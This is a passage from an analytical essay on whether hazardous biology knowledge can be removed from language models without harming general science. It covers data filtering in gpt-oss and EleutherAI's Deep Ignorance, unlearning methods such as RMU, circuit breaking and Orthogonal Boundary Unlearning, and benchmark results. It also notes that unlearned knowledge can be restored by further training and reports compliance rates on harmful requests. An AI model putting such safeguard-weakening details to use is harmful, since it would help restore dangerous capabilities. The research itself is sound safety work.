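One test was a 108-question version of ProtocolQA that required short written answers. Every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' ability, and OpenAI corrected it and retested them all. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the work under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review.

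Models may have seen published protocols during training, so OpenAI also built a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions in which an experiment fails because someone carried out a step badly. For example, a harmless protocol for extracting DNA from leaves might call for grinding them to a fine powder. In the question, a student would get less DNA than expected, and the model would have to work out that the student had left the leaves in coarse flakes.

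The finished test has 52 protocols. Twelve experts answered one question on each, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its threshold. All the models scored below it, including o3, the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison.

The cut in biology text cannot explain these low scores, because o4-mini, which did not have the cut, also fell short. A safety team would not have chosen this weakness, because the models were closer to experts in obscure practical knowledge relevant to biological threats than in debugging, a skill that ordinary scientists want. On a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, though none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

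Debugging therefore looks less general than the objection implies. A model that solved nearly every problem in a mathematics competition still missed faults that an experienced laboratory worker would notice. Some of what it lacked was probably practical knowledge that people seldom write down. Data filtering cannot remove that knowledge because it was never in the data.

The shortfall dates from 2025, and models have improved since. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored higher on VCT than any other model SecureBio had tested, although models judge statements on VCT rather than write answers, as they do on TroubleshootingBench.

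### Why the match supports the objection

The comparison is strong evidence for the objection partly because OpenAI had predicted the opposite, and a developer that has filtered its data has an incentive to report that the filtering worked. The comparison also tested a large, commercially useful model, whereas much of the research on removal uses small ones, and it handled refusals in a way that addressed a common source of error.

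The result is also surprising under the product formula. If halving the biology text had halved the model's specific knowledge, success in the earlier example would have fallen from 0.72 to 0.36, but Wallace and colleagues saw no comparable drop.

The shared-mechanism claim would easily explain this result. If performance on a biology test depends mostly on general reasoning, a model that reasons as well as o4-mini will do as well on biology even if it has read less. The comparison with other developers' models also supports this explanation. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking by a statistically significant margin, even before the extra training and despite the cut in its biology text.

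### Half the text may hold nearly all the knowledge

The weak point in this argument is that removing text does not necessarily remove knowledge, because biology texts repeat one another. If the cut had deleted half the documents at random, a fact found in only one document would have had a 50% chance of disappearing. The chance would have been 1 in 32 for a fact found in five documents and about one in a million for a fact found in twenty, so everything that textbooks agree on would have survived.

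Even this may exaggerate the loss. "Downsampling", the paper's word for the cut, can mean showing the model the same documents less often, which need not remove any facts. OpenAI cut only "several" datasets, and biology also appears in general web text, news and encyclopaedias. Specific knowledge might have fallen only from 0.8 to 0.75, which would lower success in the example from 0.72 to about 0.68.

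Tests of this size could easily miss such a drop. The margin of error for the difference between two models is roughly 13 percentage points on 108 questions when both score about 40%, and about 18 points on 52 questions when both score near 30%. The true margins are somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions, but they are still too large to reliably detect a loss of four points. Wallace and colleagues warn that random error makes it hard to tell whether two models are comparable.

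The models may also have been able to search the web. OpenAI let both gpt-oss and o4-mini browse on at least one of its biology tests, and it blocked sites that could give away answers to some of the other tests. Wallace and colleagues report that browsing substantially improves scores on tests of this kind. If the models could browse in the main comparison, they could have found much of the information that the cut removed, and the result would be weak evidence of what gpt-oss had stored in its weights.

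Other differences between the models further complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training data focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, and the emphasis on science could have compensated for some of the missing biology. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI releases gpt-oss*, the company also used techniques informed by o3 and other internal models. If those techniques included training on a stronger model's answers, those answers could have restored some of the biology.

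Even a perfectly controlled comparison would not show whether a model can lose hazardous skill while keeping ordinary science. Testing that requires reducing hazardous skill first, and OpenAI's cut did not measurably reduce either one. OpenAI also halved biology text in general, so if scores had dropped, ordinary and hazardous biology might well have dropped together simply because OpenAI had cut both.

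The result counts against the popular idea that a developer can make a model noticeably less dangerous by training it on somewhat less biology text. Wallace and colleagues also infer that someone who trained gpt-oss on more biology text might gain little. But they list as a limitation that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge about the world, and that the documents removed by the hazard filters might still matter. Both can be true if the halved datasets were mostly redundant and the filtered documents were not.

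Outsiders cannot check this from what OpenAI has published. When the research group EleutherAI announced its own filtering experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), it complained that developers who mention safety filtering, including OpenAI, do not report their methods, how much they removed, or a precise measure of the effect. In that experiment, full filtering had the opposite result, substantially reducing hazard-related knowledge while preserving general knowledge.

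### Skills from many documents, facts from a few

A study from the year before gpt-oss may explain why a broad cut to the biology text had so little effect. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The study searched a sample of 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared three kinds of simple mathematical problem with factual questions.

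The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents often demonstrated a method, for instance by working through a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a general strategy from many such demonstrations and were not simply retrieving answers.

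If laboratory debugging works the same way, a model could learn to check controls and change one thing at a time from texts on chemistry, car repair and software. If 5% of the troubleshooting text in a training set concerned biology, halving the biology text would remove only 2.5% of the troubleshooting examples. By contrast, the fact that uric acid in bird droppings blocks PCR might appear in a handful of papers, and a developer who found them all could remove it.

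This explanation supports the objection that cutting biology text cannot remove general debugging skill, since most of the text that teaches it is about other subjects. But it also implies that some domain-specific facts depend on a few documents, and that a developer could remove those facts by choosing carefully which documents to cut. On this account, OpenAI's halving of the biology text was too narrow to affect general skill and too indiscriminate to remove particular facts.

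However, Ruis and colleagues did not study biology, and simple mathematics has clear procedures that apply to every problem of a given type. Debugging an experiment may depend more on facts about the materials. Even mathematics is not purely procedural, since the edit Merullo and colleagues made that suppressed memorised text also damaged arithmetic.

Rosser and Lee found a related pattern in models' habits rather than their skills. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, they removed examples of unwanted habits, such as overusing bold type, from the data for a later stage of training OLMo models. The filtering had very little effect on most of the habits they tried. A habit encouraged by many examples may survive the removal of the most obvious ones, and a skill might too, although formatting habits are very different from laboratory skills.

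Later researchers have trained models on procedures that have no subject matter. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) used sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that particular types of sequence improved particular reasoning abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gave models similarly abstract data before ordinary language, code or mathematics, and found that it improved what they learned afterwards. Neither study traced documents as Ruis and colleagues did, but both support the narrower idea that a model can acquire some general skill from text containing no facts about the world, and therefore none about biology.

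## WMDP: unlearning biology but leaving chemistry alone

Halving the biology text left gpt-oss about as good at biology as o4-mini, possibly because the cut missed the few documents that mattered most. Unlearning is more targeted. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released in March 2024. The method brought models close to guessing on hazard-related biology with a small loss of general knowledge. The researchers chose not to try it on chemistry, for a reason similar to the inseparability objection.

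### Questions next to the hazard

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

Because WMDP is a proxy benchmark, its questions test knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of hazardous knowledge. If the hazardous knowledge were how to bake croissants, the questions might cover how to make plain bread dough (a precursor), make puff pastry (a neighbour) or fold butter into dough (a component). A model that has lost all three probably can't explain how to bake croissants either, so removing the surrounding knowledge should remove much of the hazard.

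Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The product formula has the same asymmetry, since success is low whenever specific knowledge is low, no matter how good the general skill is.

To check that the proxy tracks the real hazard, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld from the public set as too sensitive. One of their models, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the unlearning extended to facts more dangerous than the published ones. But the withheld questions were written by the same process and test the same kind of recall, so they don't show whether the model became worse at debugging a hazardous experiment.

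### Disturbing some activations and holding others steady

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues developed, spoils these numbers when the text is hazardous:

1. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one and train the other.
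2. Choose a layer and a random direction, u, and keep both fixed throughout.
3. Give the trainable copy hazardous text, and adjust its weights so that the activations at that layer move towards a distant point in the direction u.
4. Give both copies harmless text, and adjust the trainable copy so that its activations stay close to those of the frozen one.
5. Repeat, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

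Later layers have learned to interpret ordinary activations and can do little with the distorted ones. In symbols, training minimises

L = L(forget) + α · L(retain)

L(forget) = average over hazardous tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L(retain) = average over harmless tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

M_updated(t) and M_frozen(t) are the two copies' activations at token t, and ‖·‖² is squared distance. c sets how far away the target point is, and α sets how heavily training penalises changes on harmless text.

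Suppose each token had only two activations instead of thousands. With u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 10, the target is (8, 6). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) contributes 7² + 4² = 65 to the forget term, and training lowers that figure by moving the activations towards the target. If the same training shifts a harmless token from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2), the retain term rises by 0.25, which is multiplied by α = 100 to give a penalty of 25.

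The first version of the paper called the method CUT and derived the direction from keywords for the hazardous topics. RMU uses a random direction and still works, so it evidently doesn't need to find where the model stores hazardous facts. It does require hazardous and harmless text to produce different activations at the chosen layer. If the activations were alike, no change to the weights could shift them for hazardous text without also shifting them for harmless text.

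The choice of text therefore matters a great deal. For biology, the forget set consisted of biomedical papers, including those the question writers had used. For cybersecurity, it consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues also collected harmless biology and computing text for the retain set, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, because text too similar to the forget set risked reteaching the model what it had just unlearned. This risk gives the objection some support. Using Wikipedia also left RMU with few examples of the related biology it was supposed to preserve.

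### Scores before and after

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after RMU. The figure in brackets is the fraction of above-chance accuracy that remains after RMU, where 1 means no loss and 0 means guessing. MMLU is a test of 57 academic subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 (0.16) | 44.0 → 28.2 (0.17) | 58.1 → 57.1 (0.97) |
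| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 (0.11) | 49.7 → 29.0 (0.16) | 72.6 → 70.6 (0.96) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 (0.18) | 52.0 → 30.8 (0.21) | 68.2 → 67.1 (0.97) |

The models lost more than 80% of their measurable hazard-related biology knowledge but 3–4% of their broad academic knowledge. More capable models tend to score higher on WMDP, yet Li and colleagues lowered the hazardous biology score far more than the broad knowledge score. This is hard to reconcile with a strict claim that the two rely on the same mechanism, at least for recall of facts.

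The result also depended on the method. Li and colleagues tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, and all did worse. One of them, LLMU, removed about 40% of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU but only 11% on WMDP biology. Anyone who tried only LLMU might well have concluded that the objection was right.

An average over 57 subjects can hide a large loss in one of them. Li and colleagues published results for individual subjects from the first version of the method, CUT:

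| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target) | 44.2 → 40.5 | 54.4 → 50.2 |

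The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the first version, describes general knowledge as nearly untouched. That is fair for college biology, where the models kept 98% and 90% of their above-chance accuracy, but not for virology, where their scores fell to chance or very near it. Yi-34B also lost almost two thirds of its above-chance accuracy in computer security and more than a third in college computer science. Li and colleagues report that the revised method, RMU, also greatly reduces scores in virology and computer security.

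MMLU's virology questions are introductory, so losing this knowledge would affect medical students as well as specialists, and it is a real loss to science. But the loss matched the topic of the forget set. If RMU had removed a general reasoning skill, we would expect college biology scores to have fallen too. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the retain set, because its Wikipedia articles could not specify exactly which virology knowledge RMU should keep.

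The same paper includes a harmless version of the experiment, in which CUT removed ordinary school and university subjects from Zephyr-7B. After the model unlearned physics, its physics score fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, while its mathematics score fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. Unlearning law did much more damage to knowledge the model should have kept. Its score in international and professional law fell from 56.7% to 22.9%, but its jurisprudence score also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%, and its overall MMLU score dropped by nearly eight points. The result for economics was in between. The mathematics score had little room to fall, because it started less than ten points above chance, but the contrast with law still suggests that some fields are much easier to separate than others.

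None of these tests measured the skills at the centre of the objection, such as reading a protocol or diagnosing a failed experiment. The models answered each multiple-choice question directly, by rating the four letters. A model might keep its MMLU score and still become worse at troubleshooting a PCR, and Li and colleagues didn't test for this.

Li and colleagues checked whether the knowledge was still in the model but hidden. They trained a simple classifier to pick out the right answer from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to give wrong answers at the last step. However, post-training unlearning has generally proved reversible, and Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost score.

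### Why chemistry stayed in

WMDP includes chemistry questions, but Li and colleagues used them only for measurement. They were unsure whether the benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the damage to general ability. According to TIME's *Researchers Develop New Technique to Wipe Dangerous Knowledge From AI Systems*, this was because the researchers judged that dangerous knowledge is much more tightly intertwined with general knowledge in chemistry than in biology or cybersecurity, and that chemical knowledge could do less damage.

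The first reason is plausible, and it is a significant concession from people who were promoting removal. A student who purifies aspirin by crystallisation looks for a solvent that dissolves it well when hot and badly when cold. That rule applies to thousands of other solids, as do the rules about solubility, density and purity that fill much of a chemistry course. Biology has general rules too, but much of what a virologist knows concerns one family of viruses and would not help someone growing yeast. In terms of the product formula, the domain-specific residue is probably smaller in chemistry, and every chemist needs a larger share of the remaining knowledge.

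However, the concession was a judgement made before any experiment, and the paper reports no failed attempt to unlearn chemistry. The second reason would also have counted against trying even if chemistry were easy to separate, because a smaller hazard justifies giving up less. The decision is therefore evidence of what informed supporters of removal believed in 2024, but much weaker evidence of what unlearning chemistry would do to a model.

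Scores on WMDP chemistry fell by about four points in both models, although neither had trained on a chemistry forget set. Zephyr-7B lost 19% of its above-chance accuracy in chemistry and Yi-34B lost 14%, compared with 4% and 8% on MMLU as a whole. Hazard-related chemistry may share some content or vocabulary with the biology and cybersecurity that the models unlearned. But the drops are small, and they don't show how much general ability the models would have lost if they had been trained to unlearn chemistry too.

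The decision to unlearn cybersecurity is harder to reconcile with the stated reasoning. Li and colleagues write that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attack and defence, and after unlearning, Yi-34B's computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. They considered biology the best candidate for unlearning because some of its hazardous knowledge has little defensive value. They think a model could lose the history of weapons programmes, for example, without becoming much worse at general biology or at developing countermeasures.

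The WMDP Benchmark proposes keeping two models when hazardous knowledge also has legitimate uses. Ordinary users would get the unlearned version, while approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals, would get the full one. This accepts part of the objection, since nobody would need the full model if removing the knowledge did not hinder science. The arrangement also works only if the developer controls access, and it would not help a student or small laboratory without approval.

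### Harmful requests in six sciences

Multiple-choice scores don't show how an unlearned model responds when someone asks it for help. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 harmful requests, 500 from each of six fields, based on hazards named in laws and official standards. GPT-5 judged whether each response broke a safety policy, and it agreed with human labels about 85% of the time. The table gives the percentage of responses judged to break the policy before and after RMU.

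| Field | Zephyr-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 93.0 → 87.0 | 79.2 → 57.2 |
| Chemistry | 75.0 → 77.8 | 67.0 → 65.8 |
| Medicine | 91.0 → 90.6 | 84.2 → 83.2 |
| Pharmacology | 98.0 → 97.8 | 96.0 → 97.4 |
| Physics | 91.4 → 92.2 | 77.4 → 80.4 |
| Psychology | 93.6 → 92.4 | 79.6 → 80.8 |
| All | 90.3 → 89.6 | 80.6 → 77.5 |

The tiny overall improvement came entirely from biology. Across the other five fields, the average rate rose slightly in both models. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the safety gain came mainly from weaker performance in biology and did not transfer to other subjects. They add that choosing which knowledge to remove remains difficult.

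This result is discouraging for RMU as a general safety measure, but it points toward hazardous skills being separable from general reasoning. If RMU had worked by damaging a general skill that every harmful project needs, the models should also have become less able to help in physics and pharmacology. There was also little reason to expect an effect on chemistry. Jiang and colleagues describe the models as having unlearned chemistry, but they report MMLU scores identical to those of Li and colleagues, whose models had unlearned only biology and cybersecurity.

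The test has an important weakness for this purpose because it measures compliance more than competence. Under the judge's instructions, any direct attempt to help is a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology but makes up an answer would still fail. This probably explains part of the gap between Zephyr-7B's near-chance score on WMDP biology and its 87% violation rate. Another likely reason is that many of the biology requests concern topics outside the forget set.

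### Protecting the harmless neighbour

Among harmless subjects, RMU reduced performance most in those close to the target, and its retain set contained little from them. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, which Ronchetti published in October 2026, starts from harmless examples close to the target. They come from *ConceptGuard*, whose developers had GPT-5 rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one about the same concept. For instance, a question about breaking into a network might become one about securing it.

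The harmless half of each pair marks out what the edit must leave alone. The activations from harmless requests vary mostly along a few directions, and Ronchetti confined his changes to the others. If the columns of a matrix V hold the protected directions (enough of them to cover 95% of the variation in the main experiments), then

P = I − V·Vᵀ

is a projector. It deletes the part of any activation that lies along the protected directions and keeps the rest. When the model later trains on hazardous text, its change to the weights, ΔW, acts on P·h instead of on the incoming activations, h. For an activation that lies entirely along the protected directions, P·h is zero, so the edit has no effect.

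Suppose each token has two activations and the first is protected. The method sets the protected activation to zero before deciding what to edit. Harmless activations of (3, 0) become (0, 0), so the edit leaves them alone. Hazardous activations of (3, 2) become (0, 2), so the edit can act on the second number. The method can therefore remove only what distinguishes hazardous requests from their harmless partners.

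After the edit, Qwen3.5-4B complied with far fewer hazardous requests but had lost very little knowledge. Its accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity fell from 49.3% to 48.0%, and its MMLU score from 73.9% to 72.9%. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mostly steers the model towards refusing and leaves the facts in place. The SmolLM3-3B results support that reading, because that model almost never refused hazardous requests before or after the edit. The Qwen result is thus good evidence that a model can treat harmful and harmless requests differently, but only weak evidence that a developer can remove hazardous knowledge without removing other knowledge.

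Where the method did remove knowledge, it also reduced general ability. In Granite-4.2-3B, WMDP cybersecurity fell from 38.4% to 28.1% and MMLU from 52.4% to 32.3%. The model kept 23% of its above-chance accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity and 27% on MMLU, almost equal shares, as the objection predicts. Protecting more directions, enough to cover 99% of the variation, raised MMLU to 43.3% but also raised WMDP cybersecurity to 33.3%.

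Granite still complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests, but Ronchetti scored only whether the model answered or refused, not how good the answer was. A model could lose much of its competence in a subject and still get a perfect score.

Granite's results are the best evidence for the objection among these unlearning experiments, but they don't establish it. RMU cut above-chance WMDP cybersecurity accuracy by about 80% in other models while preserving at least 95% of their MMLU accuracy, so the problem may be Ronchetti's method or Granite itself. Ronchetti edited only the last quarter of the layers and did not run RMU on the same models. His hazardous text was also entirely about cybersecurity, and the most common concepts in the pairs are cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation, so the experiment doesn't show how well paired examples would protect ordinary virology.

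*ConceptGuard* gives RMU and three other unlearning methods a harder test than MMLU does. It first trained models on both the harmful and the harmless halves of the pairs, then tried to remove only the harmful halves. The methods reduced recitation of the harmful text but also caused large losses on the harmless text. With gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign low probability to the forget set, the smallest model's overlap with the harmful texts fell from 0.63 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its overlap with the harmless texts from 0.67 to 0.18. For two of the models, *ConceptGuard* also trained a version without the harmful halves. These versions distinguished harmful from harmless uses much better than the unlearned ones did, which is an argument for filtering the data before training.

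## Deep Ignorance: the facts removed, the reading skill left

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, so a low score afterwards may only mean that the knowledge is hidden. Filtering the training data largely avoids this problem because the model never learns the material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025, revised 2026), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those threats than the unfiltered ones, and nearly as much about most other things the team tested. But they could still answer questions about a hazard-related paper when given its abstract.

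### Choosing what to remove

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, included more scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and practice questions. When a filter removed documents, some of the remaining text was repeated so that every model trained on the same amount. Apart from chance differences between training runs, any gap in the models' scores must therefore come from the change in the text. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini lacked this control.

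To find hazard-related text, the team started with the biomedical papers that Li and colleagues had collected as a forget set for WMDP. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, and the team kept 6,178 terms for which at least 40% of uses came from hazard-related papers. They flagged any document containing two or more of these terms. The strong filter deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the web documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents.

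The filtering also removed a lot of ordinary science. A term could be on the keyword list even if up to 60% of its uses came from harmless biology papers, and a random sample of the terms includes *Taq* polymerase and a common DNA extraction kit. If the ecologist's paper on bird droppings named both, the strong filter would delete it. On a test set of labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazard-related ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

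The weak filter treats the web documents the same way but adds a classifier during annealing. The team trained this small model on about 198,000 labelled documents. It checks each suspect document and clears those it rates as harmless, so the filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents instead of 9.36%. The team replaced the removed documents with suspect documents that had passed the check, to keep the amount of science roughly constant. An extra-weak filter uses the classifier in both stages and removes only documents that the classifier rates as more likely than not to be hazard-related. It removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

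### What the models still knew

Many of the biology questions in WMDP can be guessed from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, and three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien's team therefore used two harder versions. One leaves out the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and doesn't show the model the options. Instead, the team measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Chance is 25% in both versions.

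The table's scores are percentages from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models. The figure in brackets is the fraction of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy that remains. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. LAMBADA tests reading by having the model supply the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage.

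| | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.02 (0.72) | 29.37 (0.39) | 44.13 (0.96) | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 (0.50) | 26.77 (0.16) | 44.82 (0.99) | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 (0.58) | 24.44 (0) | 43.21 (0.91) | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |

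When the answer options were hidden, the strong filter reduced accuracy on hazard-related questions to chance, while the model kept 91% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU. The weak filter removed almost as much hazard-related knowledge and barely lowered MMLU accuracy. For recall of facts, these results are hard to reconcile with the objection.

When shown the answer options, the filtered models kept at least half of their above-chance accuracy, probably in part through skill at taking tests. On the 405 guessable questions, the strongly filtered model still scored 49% and the weakly filtered one 57%, although filtering had removed most of the relevant papers from their training data. A model can reject an implausible answer without knowing the right one, so general skill made up for some of the missing knowledge. Rejecting wrong answers helps only when someone has already narrowed the possibilities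 to four, which rarely happens in a laboratory.

The team also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice questions. It trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 99,000 such questions from other fields. Both gained about two points on hazard-related biology, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The extra-weak filter removed fewer than 1% of web documents, yet it eliminated 61% of above-chance accuracy when the answer options were hidden. By contrast, halving several biology datasets had made no visible difference to gpt-oss. These results fit the idea, suggested by Ruis and colleagues' work, that a model's knowledge of particular facts depends on a few documents.

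The strongly filtered model scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered one, and the loss seems to come from annealing. Before that stage, the filtered model was slightly ahead, with 43.46% against 42.80%. The weak filter restored ordinary science to the annealing text, and nearly all of the loss disappeared. The strong filter may therefore have caused the loss by deleting harmless science by mistake, in which case a more accurate filter could avoid it. But the team trained each version only once, and the LAMBADA scores of the filtered models differ by seven points for no obvious reason, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

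In EleutherAI's announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say they were surprised that removing about a tenth of the training data did so little harm. They took this as a sign that developers are more likely to remove too little data than too much. The tests may instead have been too broad to show much of the loss in specialist science.

### Harmless biology

Deep Ignorance splits MMLU into two parts to check for damage to knowledge closer to the removed material. One part covers the 53 subjects outside biology. The other, MMLU-HSC-Bio, covers high-school and college biology, chosen as harmless knowledge that a model should keep, and is the study's most direct measure of the potential loss to science.

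*Deep Ignorance* shows the result in a bar chart without printed values, and describes the effects of filtering on general performance, including this test, as minor. Its written conclusion claims only that there was no apparent net loss in abilities outside biology. The overall MMLU score can't reliably show whether biology ability declined, because a 20-point loss in both high-school and college biology would lower the average across all 57 subjects by only 0.7 points.

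School biology is also the part most likely to survive a filter, because so many texts repeat it.

Deep Ignorance left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because they overlap with WMDP. This makes sense for separating harmless knowledge from hazard-related knowledge, but a legitimate scientist would expect the largest losses in those two subjects. Virology was also among the subjects that Li and colleagues' unlearning damaged most. The evidence that filtering preserves biology knowledge is therefore fairly good for what a student needs, but much weaker for what a virologist needs.

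### With the abstract and without it

The open-book experiment tested whether the filtered models had lost the ability to understand hazard-related papers or only the facts in them. The team took 1,000 abstracts from WMDP's biology forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert had to be able to answer the question without the abstract, while a non-expert had to find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model then took the test twice, once from memory (closed-book) and once with the abstracts provided (open-book).

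A harmless question of this kind might be which substance in bird droppings blocks PCR, with uric acid, keratin, chitin and calcium carbonate as the options. A model that had not learned the answer would have to guess. If it were given an abstract reporting that uric acid from the white part of the droppings inhibits PCR, it would only have to find that sentence and match it to an option.

The filtered models scored close to chance when they answered from memory, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given the abstract. EleutherAI suggests in its announcement that a small gap remained because the best answers combine information from the abstract with knowledge from training.

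The filtered models had seen few papers like these in training, so they must have learned to read them mainly from text on other subjects. The shared-mechanism claim therefore seems right for reading, in that the models use the same skill on hazardous and harmless papers. A defender of removal can accept this and still point out that the facts disappeared while the skill stayed, which should be impossible if the inseparability objection is right.

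The same result can also be used to support the objection. Reading papers was one of the skills cited in the objection, and the filter left it intact. Anyone who can find the right paper can give it to the model and undo much of the filter's effect. On this view, the filter removed facts that a search can replace and left the skill that makes a model useful to a weapon builder.

The two sides disagree more about how easily the missing facts can be found elsewhere than about the experiment itself. The team gave each model the right abstract every time, which EleutherAI compares to a search tool that never returns anything irrelevant. Real searches are harder, as the LABBench2 results suggest. The questions also tested very easy reading comprehension, since a model only had to match a sentence to an option. Following a 20-page protocol and noticing that one step won't work with the equipment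 available takes more background knowledge, so filtered models might do worse at it. Both points suggest that the open-book scores overstate how fully a search would restore lost ability, although search tools have improved a great deal since 2025.

The open-book result is mostly good news for science. EleutherAI points out that a developer who keeps a model's weights private could put dual-use knowledge in a separate database and give only trusted users access to it. Li and colleagues had proposed keeping two versions of the model for the same purpose. With a database, a single filtered model could serve everyone, and a virologist with access would get back most of what the filter had removed.

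### A reading skill that failed in one subject

O'Brien's team also tried to impair the model's ability to read hazardous text, using a method called circuit breaking on a model that had finished training. The method resembles RMU, which pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed distant point. Circuit breaking instead makes them orthogonal, or at right angles, to the original activations. Two lists of activations are orthogonal when multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero. If a hazardous token produced (3, 4) before circuit breaking, for example, training might move it to (4, −3), because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. As in RMU, a second part of the training holds the activations for harmless text steady.

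In some versions, the team added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to suppress it anyway.

After circuit breaking, the filtered models failed the open-book test, answering hazard-related questions badly even when the prompt contained the answer. The next table shows their other scores, again in per cent.

| | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
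|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| + circuit breaking | 25.46 | 26.77 | 41.45 | 53.64 | 54.40 |
| + circuit breaking and adversarial training | 29.95 | 23.88 | 43.52 | 56.01 | 55.84 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| + circuit breaking | 25.00 | 26.12 | 39.45 | 47.56 | 48.03 |
| + circuit breaking and adversarial training | 27.76 | 23.98 | 42.08 | 52.75 | 56.18 |

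With adversarial training, both models kept about 93% of their above-chance accuracy on MMLU and lost nothing on LAMBADA or HellaSwag. Circuit breaking alone lowered general scores more, and the strongly filtered model lost about a fifth of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and a quarter on HellaSwag.

The LAMBADA scores matter most here because LAMBADA tests reading. Models that could no longer use a hazard-related abstract were as good as before at following an ordinary passage to its end. They seem to have lost a skill in one domain only, which should be impossible if the objection is right. This loss goes beyond missing knowledge, because the abstract supplied the facts.

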